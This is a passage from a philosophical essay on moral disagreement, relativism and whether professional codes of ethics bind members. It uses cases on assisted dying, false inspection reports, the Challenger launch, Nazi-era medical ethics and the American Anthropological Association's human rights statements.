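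Enoch's most interesting reply compares moral disagreement to disagreement about a sum. Joan and John, both intelligent and careful, do the same long calculation and get different results. We can't find a mistake in either calculation, but we conclude that there is at least one, because we already believe that a sum has only one answer. A realist who sees two careful people disagree about drug laws can likewise conclude that one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who insists that neither has is assuming that realism is false.

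This shows that the objection doesn't refute a convinced realist, but gives an undecided person no reason to become one. Enoch accepts that apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism for people who start out neutral. Zhuang (2025) tries to strengthen the objection in *Which Form of the Argument from Moral Disagreement Could Pose a Challenge*, arguing that it needn't beg the question if we state it in terms of peers, people equally well placed to judge. Many philosophers think that someone should become less confident when she finds that a peer disagrees with her.

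When Joan and John disagree about a sum, each should doubt their own result until they have checked it, but neither should doubt that the sum has an answer. Similarly, disagreement among moral peers is a better reason for doubting our answers than for doubting that there are any. The cases differ, though, because Joan and John can check their work by a method they both accept. Tersman also notes that this doubt doesn't extend to all of morality, since hardly anyone denies that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children.

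The parity objection that relativists face also applies to other critics of realism, because philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about free will, causation and realism itself.

### A clause on assisted dying

Suppose a medical association's code forbids doctors to help patients end their lives, although the country's law allows it. A hospice doctor supports the clause because she thinks it is always wrong for a doctor to help bring about a death. A cancer specialist thinks it is cruel to refuse a clear-minded dying patient who asks for this help. Both have looked after hundreds of dying patients, and each knows the other's arguments well.

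A realist will say that these two doctors can't both be right, a claim the equal-validity premise rules out. But the association can't learn from realism alone which of them to believe. As Enoch notes, someone can be a realist without yet having any view about what the moral truths are. Ross's duties don't settle the matter either, because the doctors agree that they should do good and avoid harm but disagree about whether an early death harms a patient who wants it.

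Some of the usual explanations of disagreement may apply. The doctors may disagree about how well drugs can control pain, or about whether legal assisted dying puts pressure on old and disabled people, and research could help with both questions. But they could agree on both and still disagree about a patient whose pain no drug relieves and whom nobody has pressed to die. Neither doctor has anything obvious to gain from her opinion.

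The association might conclude that the question has no correct answer. Some realists allow for this because they think certain values can't be weighed against each other precisely. Enoch objects that both sides would then be mistaken, since each thinks there is an answer. The association would also be mistaken if it presented its ban as a moral truth or replaced the ban with a moral duty to help.

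So realism allows a clause to be true but doesn't assure us that it is. A committee of doctors wrote this one, probably by majority vote, and a vote can no more settle a moral truth than it can settle a sum. The case for the rule against false inspection reports is much stronger, because nearly every engineer accepts it, including many who break it, and the few who reject it usually have something to gain. If disagreement among peers should make them less confident, an engineering board can be far surer than the medical association that the person in front of it did wrong.

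Even if the hospice doctor is right, the association needs a separate reason for punishing the specialist. People do many wrong things that no organisation may punish. If a friend breaks a promise to help me move house, he wrongs me, but a professional body should not fine him for it. Professions also enforce some rules, such as those about how to keep records, that nobody would consider moral truths if the profession didn't need a common practice.

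In discussing whether morality consists of God's commands, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that the power to enforce a command doesn't make it legitimate, and that creating something doesn't give the creator a right to control it. The same is true of a medical association, which wrote the code and can expel the specialist. The entry adds that a convention seems to give people reason to comply only if it is just, reasonable or good in some other way, and that this standard can't itself be a mere convention.

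Realists can accept that there is such a standard, but they still have to say what it is and show that the code meets it. The obvious candidate is protecting the public. It justifies disciplining the engineer, because the people who walk under the structure never agreed to the risk. It is much harder to apply to the specialist, whose patient asked for her help. The hospice doctor may say the ban protects other patients, and the specialist may say it leaves this one without help, so the argument about whether to enforce the clause repeats much of the argument about whether it is right. The association would have a simpler case if it could show that the specialist had bound herself to the code by joining, because its case wouldn't depend on which doctor is right.

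## Can a code bind members who disagree about morality?

The cancer specialist who thinks it cruel to refuse a dying patient joined her medical association by choice. If joining bound her to its code, the association could hold her to the ban on assisted dying without proving her wrong about it. Two philosophers have theories on which an agreement can bind people in something like this way. Gilbert Harman, the relativist, thinks morality itself rests on agreement. Michael Davis, who writes on engineering ethics, makes the more modest claim that a professional code rests on agreement.

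### Harman's theory

Harman's *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of an article he published in 1975, holds that morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement about how to deal with one another. Each member need only intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others also intend to. On this view, a judgment that someone ought to do something makes sense only relative to such an agreement.

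The theory covers only what Harman calls inner judgments, which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Such a judgment implies that the person has a reason that could motivate him, and that the speaker endorses this reason. Calling someone evil or an institution unjust implies neither.

Harman's example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else. His job today is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt, and our arguments would only make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because this would imply that our moral considerations carry weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

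Harman likewise thinks that "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds odd and too weak. He argues that the size of the crime doesn't explain this. Someone who believed that Stalin foresaw and dreaded millions of deaths, but went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was worse, could say without oddity that Stalin ought not to have done it. That Stalin would have felt the force of the objection, whereas Hitler showed by his actions that it could have no force for him.

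Harman still allows us to say that Hitler was evil, that what he did was wrong, and that it should never have happened. He objects only to saying that it was wrong *of Hitler*.

Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four places, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given motives M and considerations C, D is the act that person A has the best reasons to do. Speakers usually leave C and M unstated. A spy whose friend has found him out can invoke motives he doesn't share by saying, "As a citizen, you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

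Harman proposes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement. His evidence is that most people think a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who need organs, although they also think he should help as many patients as he can. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, but it makes sense if morality is a bargain between people of unequal power. Everyone gains from a strict rule against harming others, but the rich and strong would do most of the helping under an equally strict rule of mutual aid, so they agree only to a weaker one.

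Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, disputes both parts of the case. It makes no sense to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, but the gangster understands "ought". He would agree if someone told him that his job was to kill Ortcutt and he ought to get on with it, so it also makes sense to tell him that he ought not to. Telling him so is merely pointless, because he won't listen, and there may be a point in saying it about him to someone who is wavering. As for the bargain, Lomasky cites Christopher New's observation that a strong but poor man has little to gain from a rule against harming people who are weak but rich.

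Lomasky seems right about the language, but Harman's examples still show that telling people what they ought to do will not motivate them unless they share some commitment with the speaker, as members of a profession do.

### Why a profession fits the theory better than a society does

Critics of agreement theories ask when people agreed, and how they could have refused. Harman answers that agreeing, in his sense, means having certain intentions, so people need not have agreed at any particular moment. Who belongs to the agreement and what it contains are therefore unclear. He compares moral understandings to those among acrobats or orchestra players, who can recognise a breach without being able to state the rule.

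Engineers have much less trouble of this kind because they chose their work and its rules are written down. In *The profession of engineering* (1998), Davis says that membership requires a certain kind of knowledge, now usually certified by a degree, and a commitment to use it as the profession's code directs. When a colleague tells the engineer who signed without inspecting that he should not have done it, she can point to a written rule and to the title he signed under.

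A profession also makes it easier to answer Kagan's question of which of a person's groups counts. People rely on an engineer's report because an engineer signed it, so it makes sense to judge the report by the engineers' code. It doesn't matter that everyone at his firm signs reports without looking at them, because he offered the public his signature as an engineer, not his firm's opinion. His religion or nationality may impose other duties on him, but those don't change what he promises by signing as an engineer.

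Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, discuss Robert Lund, who switched from the engineers' group to the managers' in the middle of a decision. On 27 January 1986, Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket company Morton Thiokol, had to approve or block the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. His engineers had unanimously recommended against it, because the rubber rings that sealed the boosters had eroded most after the coldest launches, and the next morning would be near freezing. The Space Center wanted to launch. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and Lund changed his mind and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

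Luegenbiehl and Davis think Lund should have answered that a company wanting a manager's judgment should not have hired an engineer for the post. The Space Center wouldn't launch without the technical people's approval, so it was asking for Lund's judgment as an engineer.

Some conflicts remain because an engineer may belong to several societies, and their codes have not always agreed. Before the First World War, the American civil engineers' code forbade members to take any payment for a job beyond their stated charges to the client, while the electrical engineers' code allowed payments from suppliers if the client consented. The philosopher Andrew Oldenquist and the engineer Edward Slowter worried that separate codes make ethical conduct seem more relative than it is, according to *Professional Codes*, a Princeton course handout that argues against codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that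 the codes differ more in wording than in substance.

A person can also sincerely accept two moralities that conflict. Harman mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play owes obedience to the king and burial to her brother. He thinks that opposite judgments about such a person can both be true, each relative to one of the moralities she accepts. A written code helps someone in her position see what one of those moralities requires, but not which one she should follow.

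### Davis's account of a code as a convention

According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, a profession is a group of people who want to cooperate in serving an ideal because they can serve it better together. For engineers, the ideal might be the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful objects. The code is their convention about how to pursue that ideal. It protects each member from pressures such as the pressure to cut corners, by making it reasonably likely that most of the others won't take advantage of that member's good conduct.

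The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Two engineers, Nora and Paul, share the ten inspections that a town needs each month. An inspection costs the engineer $400, and a signature backed by an inspection sells for $1,000. If both inspect, each does five jobs and clears $3,000. If only Nora inspects, Paul can charge $700 for a signature and deliver it the same day. He takes eight of the ten jobs and clears $5,600, while Nora keeps two and clears $1,200. If neither inspects, buyers and insurers learn that signatures aren't backed by inspections, the price falls to $300, and each clears $1,500.

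| | Paul inspects | Paul signs unseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora inspects** | Nora $3,000, Paul $3,000 | Nora $1,200, Paul $5,600 |
| **Nora signs unseen** | Nora $5,600, Paul $1,200 | Nora $1,500, Paul $1,500 |

Nora and Paul each earn more by signing unseen, whatever the other does. But if both sign unseen, they earn half of what they would have earned if both had inspected. Even if Nora were a moral realist and Paul a relativist, and they disagreed about God and assisted dying, each would still have reason to want a rule that stopped both of them from signing unseen.

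A penalty could enforce the rule. Paul gains $2,600 a month by cheating while Nora is honest, so if the profession catches one offence in ten, the penalty must cost him more than $26,000, nearly nine months' honest earnings, to deter him. But Luegenbiehl and Davis say engineering societies generally don't enforce their codes, and most American engineers have no licence to lose. An engineer who breaks a code is likely to suffer only a guilty conscience and the disapproval of people who find out.

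So the code usually has to work through what members expect of each other. Suppose Nora and Paul will each forgo the extra $2,600 if the other is inspecting, but neither will lose business to someone who signs without inspecting. Then each will do whichever they expect the other to do. If a code is published and engineers are known to follow it, each can expect the other to inspect. These are the conditional intentions that Harman describes, with the terms written down.

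The code also gives an engineer a reason she can offer her employer for refusing a dangerous job. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that without a code, she could refuse only on personal grounds. Her employer might treat her qualms as a disability, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone who had no such qualms. If every engineer would refuse, the employer gains nothing by replacing her. Lund's approval therefore let down the engineers whose refusals had made it possible for him to refuse. He could have explained how his approval served his company and himself, but he couldn't have wanted every engineer to make the same exception.

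On this account, a code binds engineers only if they generally follow it. If they did not, Lund would have had only his private judgment to go on. Luegenbiehl and Davis think the recommendation of Lund's engineers is evidence that engineers did follow the code. In a country where every engineer signed off without inspecting, this convention would not require Nora to be the only one who inspected, though she might still have a duty to the people who use the structures.

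### Ladd's objection

In 1980, the philosopher John Ladd argued that the very idea of a professional code of ethics is confused. He thought that people can establish ethical principles only by deliberating and arguing, and that no association can settle them by a vote or impose them by its authority. Lichtenberg quotes his claim that imposing principles on others "in the guise of ethics contradicts the notion of ethics itself", because ethics presumes that people are autonomous. He also thought codes were mostly unnecessary, since nobody needs a special rule to know that professionals shouldn't lie or cheat. He added that codes encourage complacency, because professionals may conclude that everything they do is ethical if they have a code.

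Ladd is right that a vote can't make an act right or wrong. Davis can agree, because he doesn't think a code is meant to do this. In *Writing a Code of Ethics* (1999), Davis says "ethics" can mean ordinary morality, the philosophical study of morality, or a special standard that is morally permissible and governs the members of a group. A profession has its own ethics only in the last sense. It is a standard that everyone in the profession wants everyone else to follow, even if that means having to follow it too.

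Associations can vote to settle questions like the early disagreement about payments from suppliers. Honest engineers could work under a rule that forbade these payments or one that allowed them with the client's consent, but clients need to know which rule their engineer follows, and argument alone may never produce one answer. Engineers who lose the vote can still think the other rule would have been better.

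The history of medicine shows what can happen when professionals rely on personal judgment alone. Robert Baker, writing in the newsletter that Davis edited, explains that until about 1800 professional ethics was a matter of a gentleman's honour. Practitioners defended themselves against even a hint of dishonour with lawsuits, hostile pamphlets and duels. In 1792, a quarrel of this kind among surgeons at the Manchester Infirmary ended in a work stoppage just as an epidemic broke out, and the hospital turned patients away. The trustees asked a physician, Thomas Percival, to lead a committee to draw up rules. He later expanded this work into a book, *Medical Ethics*, which became a model for American medical codes. The surgeons may all have been autonomous in Ladd's sense, but their patients needed them to follow the same rules.

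Lichtenberg answers Ladd differently. She argues that punishing murder infringes people's autonomy, yet nobody thinks this is a good objection to laws against murder. We care mainly about people's motives in some cases and about their actions in others. If the word "ethics" is the problem, she says, we can call the document a code of conduct and lose nothing important.

American Nurse's advice to the nursing student takes the same approach as Davis, referring her to the code without trying to refute her relativism. She had also said that it could be hard to put away one's own moral beliefs when caring for patients of certain backgrounds. American Nurse replied that the profession doesn't expect nurses to push their beliefs away, only to recognise them and then give care by its standard. The reply doesn't explain why a relativist should accept that standard, but on Davis's account the reason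 is that the student will benefit every day from a trust that other nurses have earned.

Davis's reply to Ladd is weaker when members disagree about whether a rule is even permissible. The specialist thinks the ban on assisted dying makes doctors abandon patients, so she doesn't regard it as one of several acceptable rules. She doesn't want her colleagues to follow it, so by Davis's definition it is doubtful that the ban belongs to the profession's ethics. The association can answer that she accepted the code and benefits from it as a whole, and that no code could survive if members kept only the clauses they liked. This answer is fair for a rule about record-keeping, but less convincing when obeying means doing something she thinks cruel, especially since she would have to give up medicine to escape the rule.

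### The dissenter and the cheat

Lichtenberg describes the options open to a member in the specialist's position. A code creates a presumption in favour of compliance, but a member who has thought about a rule may decide that something overrides that presumption. She can then disobey quietly, or disobey while openly acknowledging her disagreement, which Lichtenberg calls conscientious noncompliance. Lichtenberg thinks the case for openness is stronger when the rule is more important.

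Open dissent matters because other people rely on the code. A doctor who announces that she won't follow the ban lets patients and colleagues decide how to respond, and gives the association a chance to reconsider the ban or discipline her. The engineer who signed without inspecting could hardly have dissented this way, because a report admitting that he hadn't inspected the structure would have been useless to his client.

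A profession can accommodate some dissent in the code itself. The 2015 edition of the American nurses' code allows a nurse to refuse on moral grounds to take part in a treatment, but not out of prejudice or convenience. Such a nurse resembles the pacifist Harman describes, who thinks it would be wrong of him to take part in killing but won't say that it is wrong of others. Harman calls the pacifist's position a morality with only one member. A hospital can usually find a colleague to take over from the nurse. The specialist is harder to accommodate, because she wants to do something the code forbids.

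A person who joins in bad faith raises a different problem. Suppose a man takes an engineering degree, uses the title to win clients, and never intends to keep the code. On Harman's theory, he is not a party to the agreement, because agreeing consists in having that intention. Harman accepts that such a person may have no reason not to pretend. So we cannot judge that it was wrong of the swindler to break the code, though we can judge this of a conscientious engineer who gives in to temptation once.

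Davis avoids this result by basing the man's commitment on his claim to be an engineer, not on what he secretly intended. In *Ethics and engineering*, Davis writes that the profession never accepts the excuse that someone is an engineer but didn't promise to follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare this commitment to the obligations that courts call contracts implied in law, which rest on what it is fair to require of someone who has benefited from his own action, whether or not he promised anything. The code applies to the man because he used the title and took the fees.

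### People outside the agreement

The neighbours who walk under the structure never joined any agreement, and the table of Nora's and Paul's earnings leaves them out. An agreement can protect outsiders, as Harman points out, but only if its members include that protection. Engineers were slow to do so. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, the electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting the client's or employer's interest a member's first professional obligation. Its duties to the public mostly concerned explaining engineering correctly. Later codes make the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount.

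Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that engineers have selfish reasons to want the newer rule. They and their families also cross bridges, and they don't want to rely only on their own qualms to keep them from doing a dangerous job. But a convention that benefits every member can also harm outsiders. The American engineers' society once forbade competitive bidding, which benefited engineers at their clients' expense, until the Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. Davis therefore requires the standard to be morally permissible as well as useful to the members.

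O'Rourke (2017), in *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, gives outsiders a larger role. She treats codes as social contracts between an organisation and the society around it, and thinks a code is ethical only if the process of writing it allows it to reflect what society expects. In some countries, medical bodies regularly consult the public when they revise their codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis object that a contract with society can't explain why early engineering codes dealt so much with how engineers should treat one another, which the public hardly cared about. They may be right about why engineers wrote codes, but outsiders have a better reason to respect a code if they were consulted about it.

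Even without a code, she could say that the engineer wronged her by vouching for something that might have fallen on her. His agreement with other engineers explains why they can hold him to account for breaking a rule, but her complaint rests on ordinary morality or, for a relativist, on a standard that condemns exposing strangers to danger.

### Why agreements bind at all

If morality rests on agreement, it is hard to say why anyone should keep the agreement. An agreement to keep agreements would raise the same question. Harman answers that to agree, in his sense, is to intend to do one's part, and that anyone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. This explains why people who have agreed usually comply, but not what someone does wrong by changing his mind when complying becomes burdensome, because once he drops the intention he has left the agreement.

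Davis relies on fairness instead. He argues that a professional standard is morally binding because it sets up a practice that members enter voluntarily and that benefits each of them if the others do their share. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick attacked principles of this kind with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening from your window. Paul, by contrast, took the title of engineer voluntarily, and he charges more for his signature because other engineers inspect before they sign.

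This makes fairness more basic than the code, and a relativist will ask whose standard of fairness applies. In most cases the member's own standard is enough. If Paul would be angry to find that Nora had been signing work she hadn't inspected and taking his clients, he already accepts that engineers shouldn't profit from each other's honesty, and by that principle he ought to inspect before signing too. He and Nora don't need to settle their other moral disagreements. If he would only admire her nerve, he doesn't accept the principle, and an individual agent relativist has no ground for saying that he breaks it. The other engineers can still take away his title without his agreement.

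## What if the profession's own standard is wrong?

Fairness gives Paul a reason to follow the engineers' code only if the code is acceptable. Davis allows for this by requiring a professional standard to be morally permissible. Professional relativists drop this requirement because they think nobody can appeal to anything outside the profession's own standard.

Individuals such as the engineer who signed without inspecting can still do wrong, but the profession is now in the position he was in under the original argument. If an act is wrong only when the profession's standard forbids it, the profession can fail to live up to its standard, but the standard can't be mistaken. On this view, the American engineers' old ban on competitive bidding can't have been unethical, even if it was illegal. If engineers generally came to accept signing without inspecting, it would become right, and the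 people who walk under the structures would have no moral grounds for complaint.

### Veatch's objection

The bioethicist Robert Veatch argued for much of his career that a profession cannot be the source of its own ethics. In *Medical Ethics: Professional or Universal?* (1972), he called professional ethics a hybrid from the start, because moral judgments are supposed to hold for everyone, while a profession's rules belong to a particular group. May (2014), reviewing one of his later books, describes him as the leading opponent of the view that the medical guild may define what doctors and patients owe each other.

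According to a review in Health Progress, a Catholic health care journal, Veatch objects to professional codes because they often impose obligations on clients as well as members. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, included a duty for patients to obey their doctors' prescriptions promptly, though no patient had agreed to this. Veatch accepts that professionals have special duties, but he thinks these must rest on norms from outside the profession that outsiders can understand.

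A professional relativist might answer that outsiders don't know enough to judge. Veatch calls this the generalisation of expertise, the assumption that technical knowledge of a subject makes someone an expert on the moral questions it raises. A heart surgeon knows the odds that an operation will give a patient another year, but that gives her no special knowledge of whether the year is worth the pain.

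Doctors may cut people open, ask them intimate questions and keep their secrets. Some philosophers of medicine conclude from this that medical ethics can't be derived from everyday morality, but outsiders can understand these permissions. We let surgeons cut us because we expect to benefit and have consented. A surgeon who cut people without consent or benefit could not defend herself by saying that surgeons approve.

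### Medical ethics in Nazi Germany

*The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common assumption that doctors in Nazi Germany had abandoned medical ethics. In 1939, Germany became one of the first countries to make medical ethics compulsory for medical students, as part of a subject called Medical Law and Professional Studies. *Lectures on Inhumanity* (Bruns and Chelouche, 2017) uses course catalogues and archives to show that officials set up a lectureship in the subject at every medical school. Most of the lecturers had joined the Nazi Party early. They taught that human beings are of unequal worth, that doctors must keep the Aryan people pure, that individuals have a duty to stay healthy, and that public health comes before the care of the individual patient.

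Rudolf Ramm, a doctor and a fervent antisemite, wrote the textbook. Its central principle was that the flourishing of the *Volk*, the nation understood as a racial community, came before everything else. Much of the book would look familiar to a medical student today. Ramm insisted on confidentiality and the best available treatment, and he told doctors to treat rich and poor alike. But he limited this equality to the "genetically healthy", and he said doctors had to break confidentiality to report hereditary illnesses so that the authorities could sterilise the patients.

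German health professionals sterilised between 310,000 and 350,000 people by force. During the war, they also took part in programmes that murdered at least 230,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses. The sterilisations complied fully with Ramm's ethics, since the law required them and his textbook explained why they were a duty. But no German law authorised the killings, which rested on a secret letter from Hitler. Ramm admitted that doctors had no legal power to shorten a life, though he urged them to promote the idea and asked the state to make it lawful.

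The doctors' motives varied. In an article by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan says that most of those who took part thought they were doing the right thing. Czech and colleagues list opportunism and authoritarian thinking as well as conviction, and note that doctors eagerly filled the posts of the Jewish colleagues they had helped to drive out. Fear is only a limited explanation, since no psychiatrist had to join the killing programmes and some declined without apparent consequences.

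### The doctor who followed the rules

Suppose two German doctors in the late 1930s each have a patient with epilepsy, a condition that the sterilisation law covered. One reports his patient to the health office, and surgeons sterilise her against her will. The other does not report his. The table shows what different relativists can say about the two doctors.

| Kind of relativism | The doctor who reported | The doctor who kept quiet |
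|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | Did wrong only if his own standard forbade reporting | Did wrong only if her own standard required reporting |
| Professional | Did no wrong | Did wrong |
| Appraiser, when a follower of Ramm is judging | Did no wrong | Did wrong |
| Appraiser, when someone who values all patients equally is judging | Did wrong | Did no wrong |

Professional relativism leads to the worst conclusions. It implies that the doctor who reported did nothing wrong and that the one who protected her patient acted wrongly. It also implies that the patient has no grounds for complaint, because she isn't a doctor and her standard doesn't count.

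An individual agent relativist can at least defend the doctor who kept quiet, if she followed her conscience. He can condemn the doctor who made the report only if that doctor had doubts or violated his own principles. An appraiser relativist whose own standard values all patients equally can condemn the reporting without reservation, and so can an expressivist. But neither will find a neutral fact that proves Ramm wrong. Harman could say that the sterilisations were wrong, but if the doctor had no motive to care about the patient, Harman would not say that it was wrong *of the doctor* to report the patient, just as he would not say that it was wrong of Hitler to do what he did.

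A professional relativist may object that the standard belonged to the state, not the profession. The regime expelled Jewish and dissident doctors and put its own people in charge of medical schools and professional associations. If the expelled doctors still counted as members, the profession's standard was never Ramm's. This has some force, but doctors joined the Nazi Party in higher proportions than any other profession, and several medical journals welcomed the Nuremberg race laws. The defence also depends on the regime having imposed the standard. If German doctors had adopted Ramm's principles by a free vote, a professional relativist would have had to approve of them.

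### Criticism from inside

Group relativists can criticise a profession's rules by showing that they conflict with its own deeper principles. Doctors' practice of bleeding pneumonia patients conflicted with medicine's principles in this way. Ramm's ethics is open to criticism on several points. He praised the Hippocratic Oath as a lasting moral demand. He wrote that doctors had a noble duty to protect old and weak people even when they had lost their mental capacity, but then described some disabled people as a burden on the nation. His theory of race was also false. The officials who drafted the Nuremberg laws could not define race biologically, so they relied on criteria such as religious affiliation.

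Internal criticism sometimes worked. On 3 August 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killing of psychiatric patients in a sermon that circulated widely. He warned that, by the same reasoning, the state could kill badly wounded soldiers when they came home. His listeners didn't need a new moral principle to understand the objection. Three weeks later, Hitler suspended the transports to the gas chambers, partly because of public unrest.

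But the killings went on in other institutions, where doctors and nurses starved or drugged about 120,000 people to death by the end of the war. Appeals to shared principles also protect mainly the people those principles already cover. Nobody organised similar protests for the Jews, and von Galen's sermon even blamed them for their own misfortunes.

Correcting the profession's factual mistakes would not have been enough either. Czech and colleagues report that the officials who chose victims for the gas chambers seem to have cared less about heredity than about whether a patient could work. They justified the killings as a way to free hospital beds and money for the war. A doctor could have given up every false belief about race and genes and still accepted that reasoning if he thought only the nation's strength mattered.

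We can't assume that such a doctor has misunderstood medicine, or that its deepest principle is the good of the patient. Bruns and Chelouche doubt that medicine has "eternal values" of this kind, because their evidence shows how far politics can shape what doctors believe. Their evidence concerns the values doctors have accepted, so it doesn't show that all such values are equally good. But it undermines the hope that every profession has a decent core principle that critics can appeal to.

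### The anthropologists' statement

Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in 1947, when the United Nations was drafting a declaration of human rights. That year the American Anthropological Association published its *Statement on Human Rights* in the name of its executive board. It is the nearest thing to a profession's official endorsement of relativism. The board argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultural differences. It also cited what it called a scientific fact, that "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered". From these claims it concluded that standards and values are relative.

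The board had a serious purpose. It wrote that Europeans and Americans had used belief in their own superiority to justify exploiting other peoples and, in some places, exterminating them. But if nobody can rank cultures, as the board held on scientific grounds, that is no more a reason to respect them all than to despise them all. The board also wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". By that definition, a dissenter can't be freer than her society allows.

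The board knew that some societies oppress their own people or conquer others. In these cases, it proposed appealing to a people's "underlying cultural values" to make them see what their governments were doing. The anthropologist Julian Steward suspected that the board had added this as a loophole to exclude Nazi Germany from its tolerance, and he called it "the fatal breach in the dyke". He doubted that the board meant to approve of the caste system in India or racial segregation in the United States. He wrote that anthropologists either tolerate everything or fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms. He also argued that because anthropologists themselves stress how closely the parts of a culture fit together, they should not expect to find good values underneath a bad political system.

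The choice Steward offers is too stark, because an appraiser relativist can oppose conquest by her own standard without claiming that science supports her. But his main criticism is correct. Whether the board tolerated every cultural value or disapproved of some, it took a moral position, and it had said that neither position had a scientific basis.

It is unclear how many anthropologists agreed with the board. In its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, the American Anthropological Association says that the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, and that people later came to treat it as something like an official position. But in *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale quotes a 1947 letter in which Herskovits tells the association's leaders that he has revised his draft so that it can go to the United Nations "from the Association".

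The American Anthropological Association's members did vote on its 1999 *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which effectively replaced the 1947 statement that *Anthropology, Human Rights, and Three (Miniature) Generations* calls "deplored". In the declaration, the association accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a baseline and took on a responsibility to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. In 2020, it went further and called human rights "inherent in human existence", while adding that their universality rests partly on their "contingency and contextual relativity". The association thinks this takes it beyond the dispute between universalism and relativism, but it seems to me to take the universalist side. If rights are inherent in human existence, a society can't abolish them by rejecting them,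 though societies may reasonably differ over how to interpret them.

Meanwhile, anthropologists were writing rules for themselves. In December 1948, eighteen months after the board finished its statement, the association's council passed a resolution urging institutions to let researchers publish freely, as long as the researchers protected the people they studied (reprinted in *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*). In 1971, the association adopted fuller principles, which put the interests of those people first and ruled out secret research. The current code (American Anthropological Association, 2012) begins with a duty to do no harm. The association doesn't judge complaints against members, so it relies on guidance and education to uphold the code.

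These rules forbid secret reports to sponsors, faked evidence and research on people who haven't consented, so relativism didn't make them empty. The board's relativism was about cultures, so individual anthropologists could still do wrong. The rules also apply only to anthropologists, not to the people they study, so an anthropologist can follow them without judging anyone else's way of life.

The anthropologist can't always avoid such judgments. Suppose the elders of a village agree to a study and order a young woman to take part. By the village's standard, the elders may decide for her. Under the 2012 code, anthropologists must avoid research where consent may not be truly voluntary, so the anthropologist should not interview her. The code makes the young woman's own choice decisive, whatever her society thinks of it. That is hard to reconcile with the board's claim that she is free only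 as her society defines freedom.

### Wong's limits on moralities

David Wong gives the best relativist answer to Ramm. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he treats morality as something people developed to make cooperation possible when their interests conflict, and to help each person form a coherent character and a worthwhile life. Human nature limits which moralities can do this. Since people won't go on helping others who never help them, any adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity. People in every society also disagree about morality, so Wong thinks an adequate morality must place some value on living peacefully with those who disagree.

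He also argues that a morality that puts some people's interests below others' must be justifiable to the people it puts lower without relying on falsehoods, because cooperation works better when people accept the rules voluntarily. Defenders of slavery and of the subordination of women have usually relied on false claims about what slaves and women are like.

Several different moralities can meet these requirements. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong compares traditions that give most weight to relationships and community with traditions that give most weight to individual rights. He thinks both can be adequate, and that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities. A medical code can therefore give the community considerable weight without resembling Ramm's. Doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases, for example, and Wong can accept a profession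 that gives the community more weight than ours does.

Ramm's ethics fails Wong's test for Jews and people with supposed hereditary diseases, because its justification depended on falsehoods about them. The patients who couldn't work are a harder case. An official could truthfully tell such a patient that the army needed his bed. Wong could say that no patient could accept this as a reason for killing him, and that nobody can rely on a system of cooperation that stops protecting anyone who becomes too ill to contribute. Von Galen made much the same point when he spoke of wounded soldiers. But this reasoning covers people who have cooperated or might do so. It is less clear why a morality whose purpose is cooperation must protect someone severely disabled from birth who will never be able to take part. Wong could appeal to the parents, who take part and love their child, but then the child's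 protection would depend on someone else's interests.

Wong's limits may be objective moral principles under another name, since they apply to every society, including those that reject them, and no profession could exempt itself from them by voting. Boghossian would presumably call this a form of absolutist relativism and ask why Wong accepts so few absolute truths.

Wong answers that the limits follow from what morality is for. Bridges are a useful comparison. Engineers can build good arch, suspension and beam bridges, and there may be no best kind. But a bridge that collapses under its own weight is a bad bridge in any country, and this follows from the purpose of bridges and the strength of materials without any moral premise.

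The comparison with a bridge is helpful but incomplete, because a person who doesn't want to cross the river doesn't need one. Suppose Ramm had conceded that his ethics was inadequate as a way for all Germans to cooperate, but said he preferred the greatness of the *Volk*. Wong could truthfully tell him that his system was a bad morality, judged by what moralities do. If that gives Ramm a reason to change regardless of what he wants, then Wong has an objective principle, close to what a realist believes in. If it gives him no reason, Wong's limits only classify moralities, and Ramm can ignore them. Wong can reasonably reply that nearly everyone needs to cooperate and so has a reason to care about the limits. A relativist can't expect to find much more authority than that.

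Wong's limits on what counts as an adequate morality are not relative to anyone's standard. He is a relativist about which adequate morality to follow, but not about whether a morality is adequate. So, unlike a professional relativist, he can say that an entire profession has adopted a bad code. He can say much less about ordinary disputes, because a medical association that forbids assisted dying and one that permits it might both be within the limits.

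### Can a new code be better than the old one?

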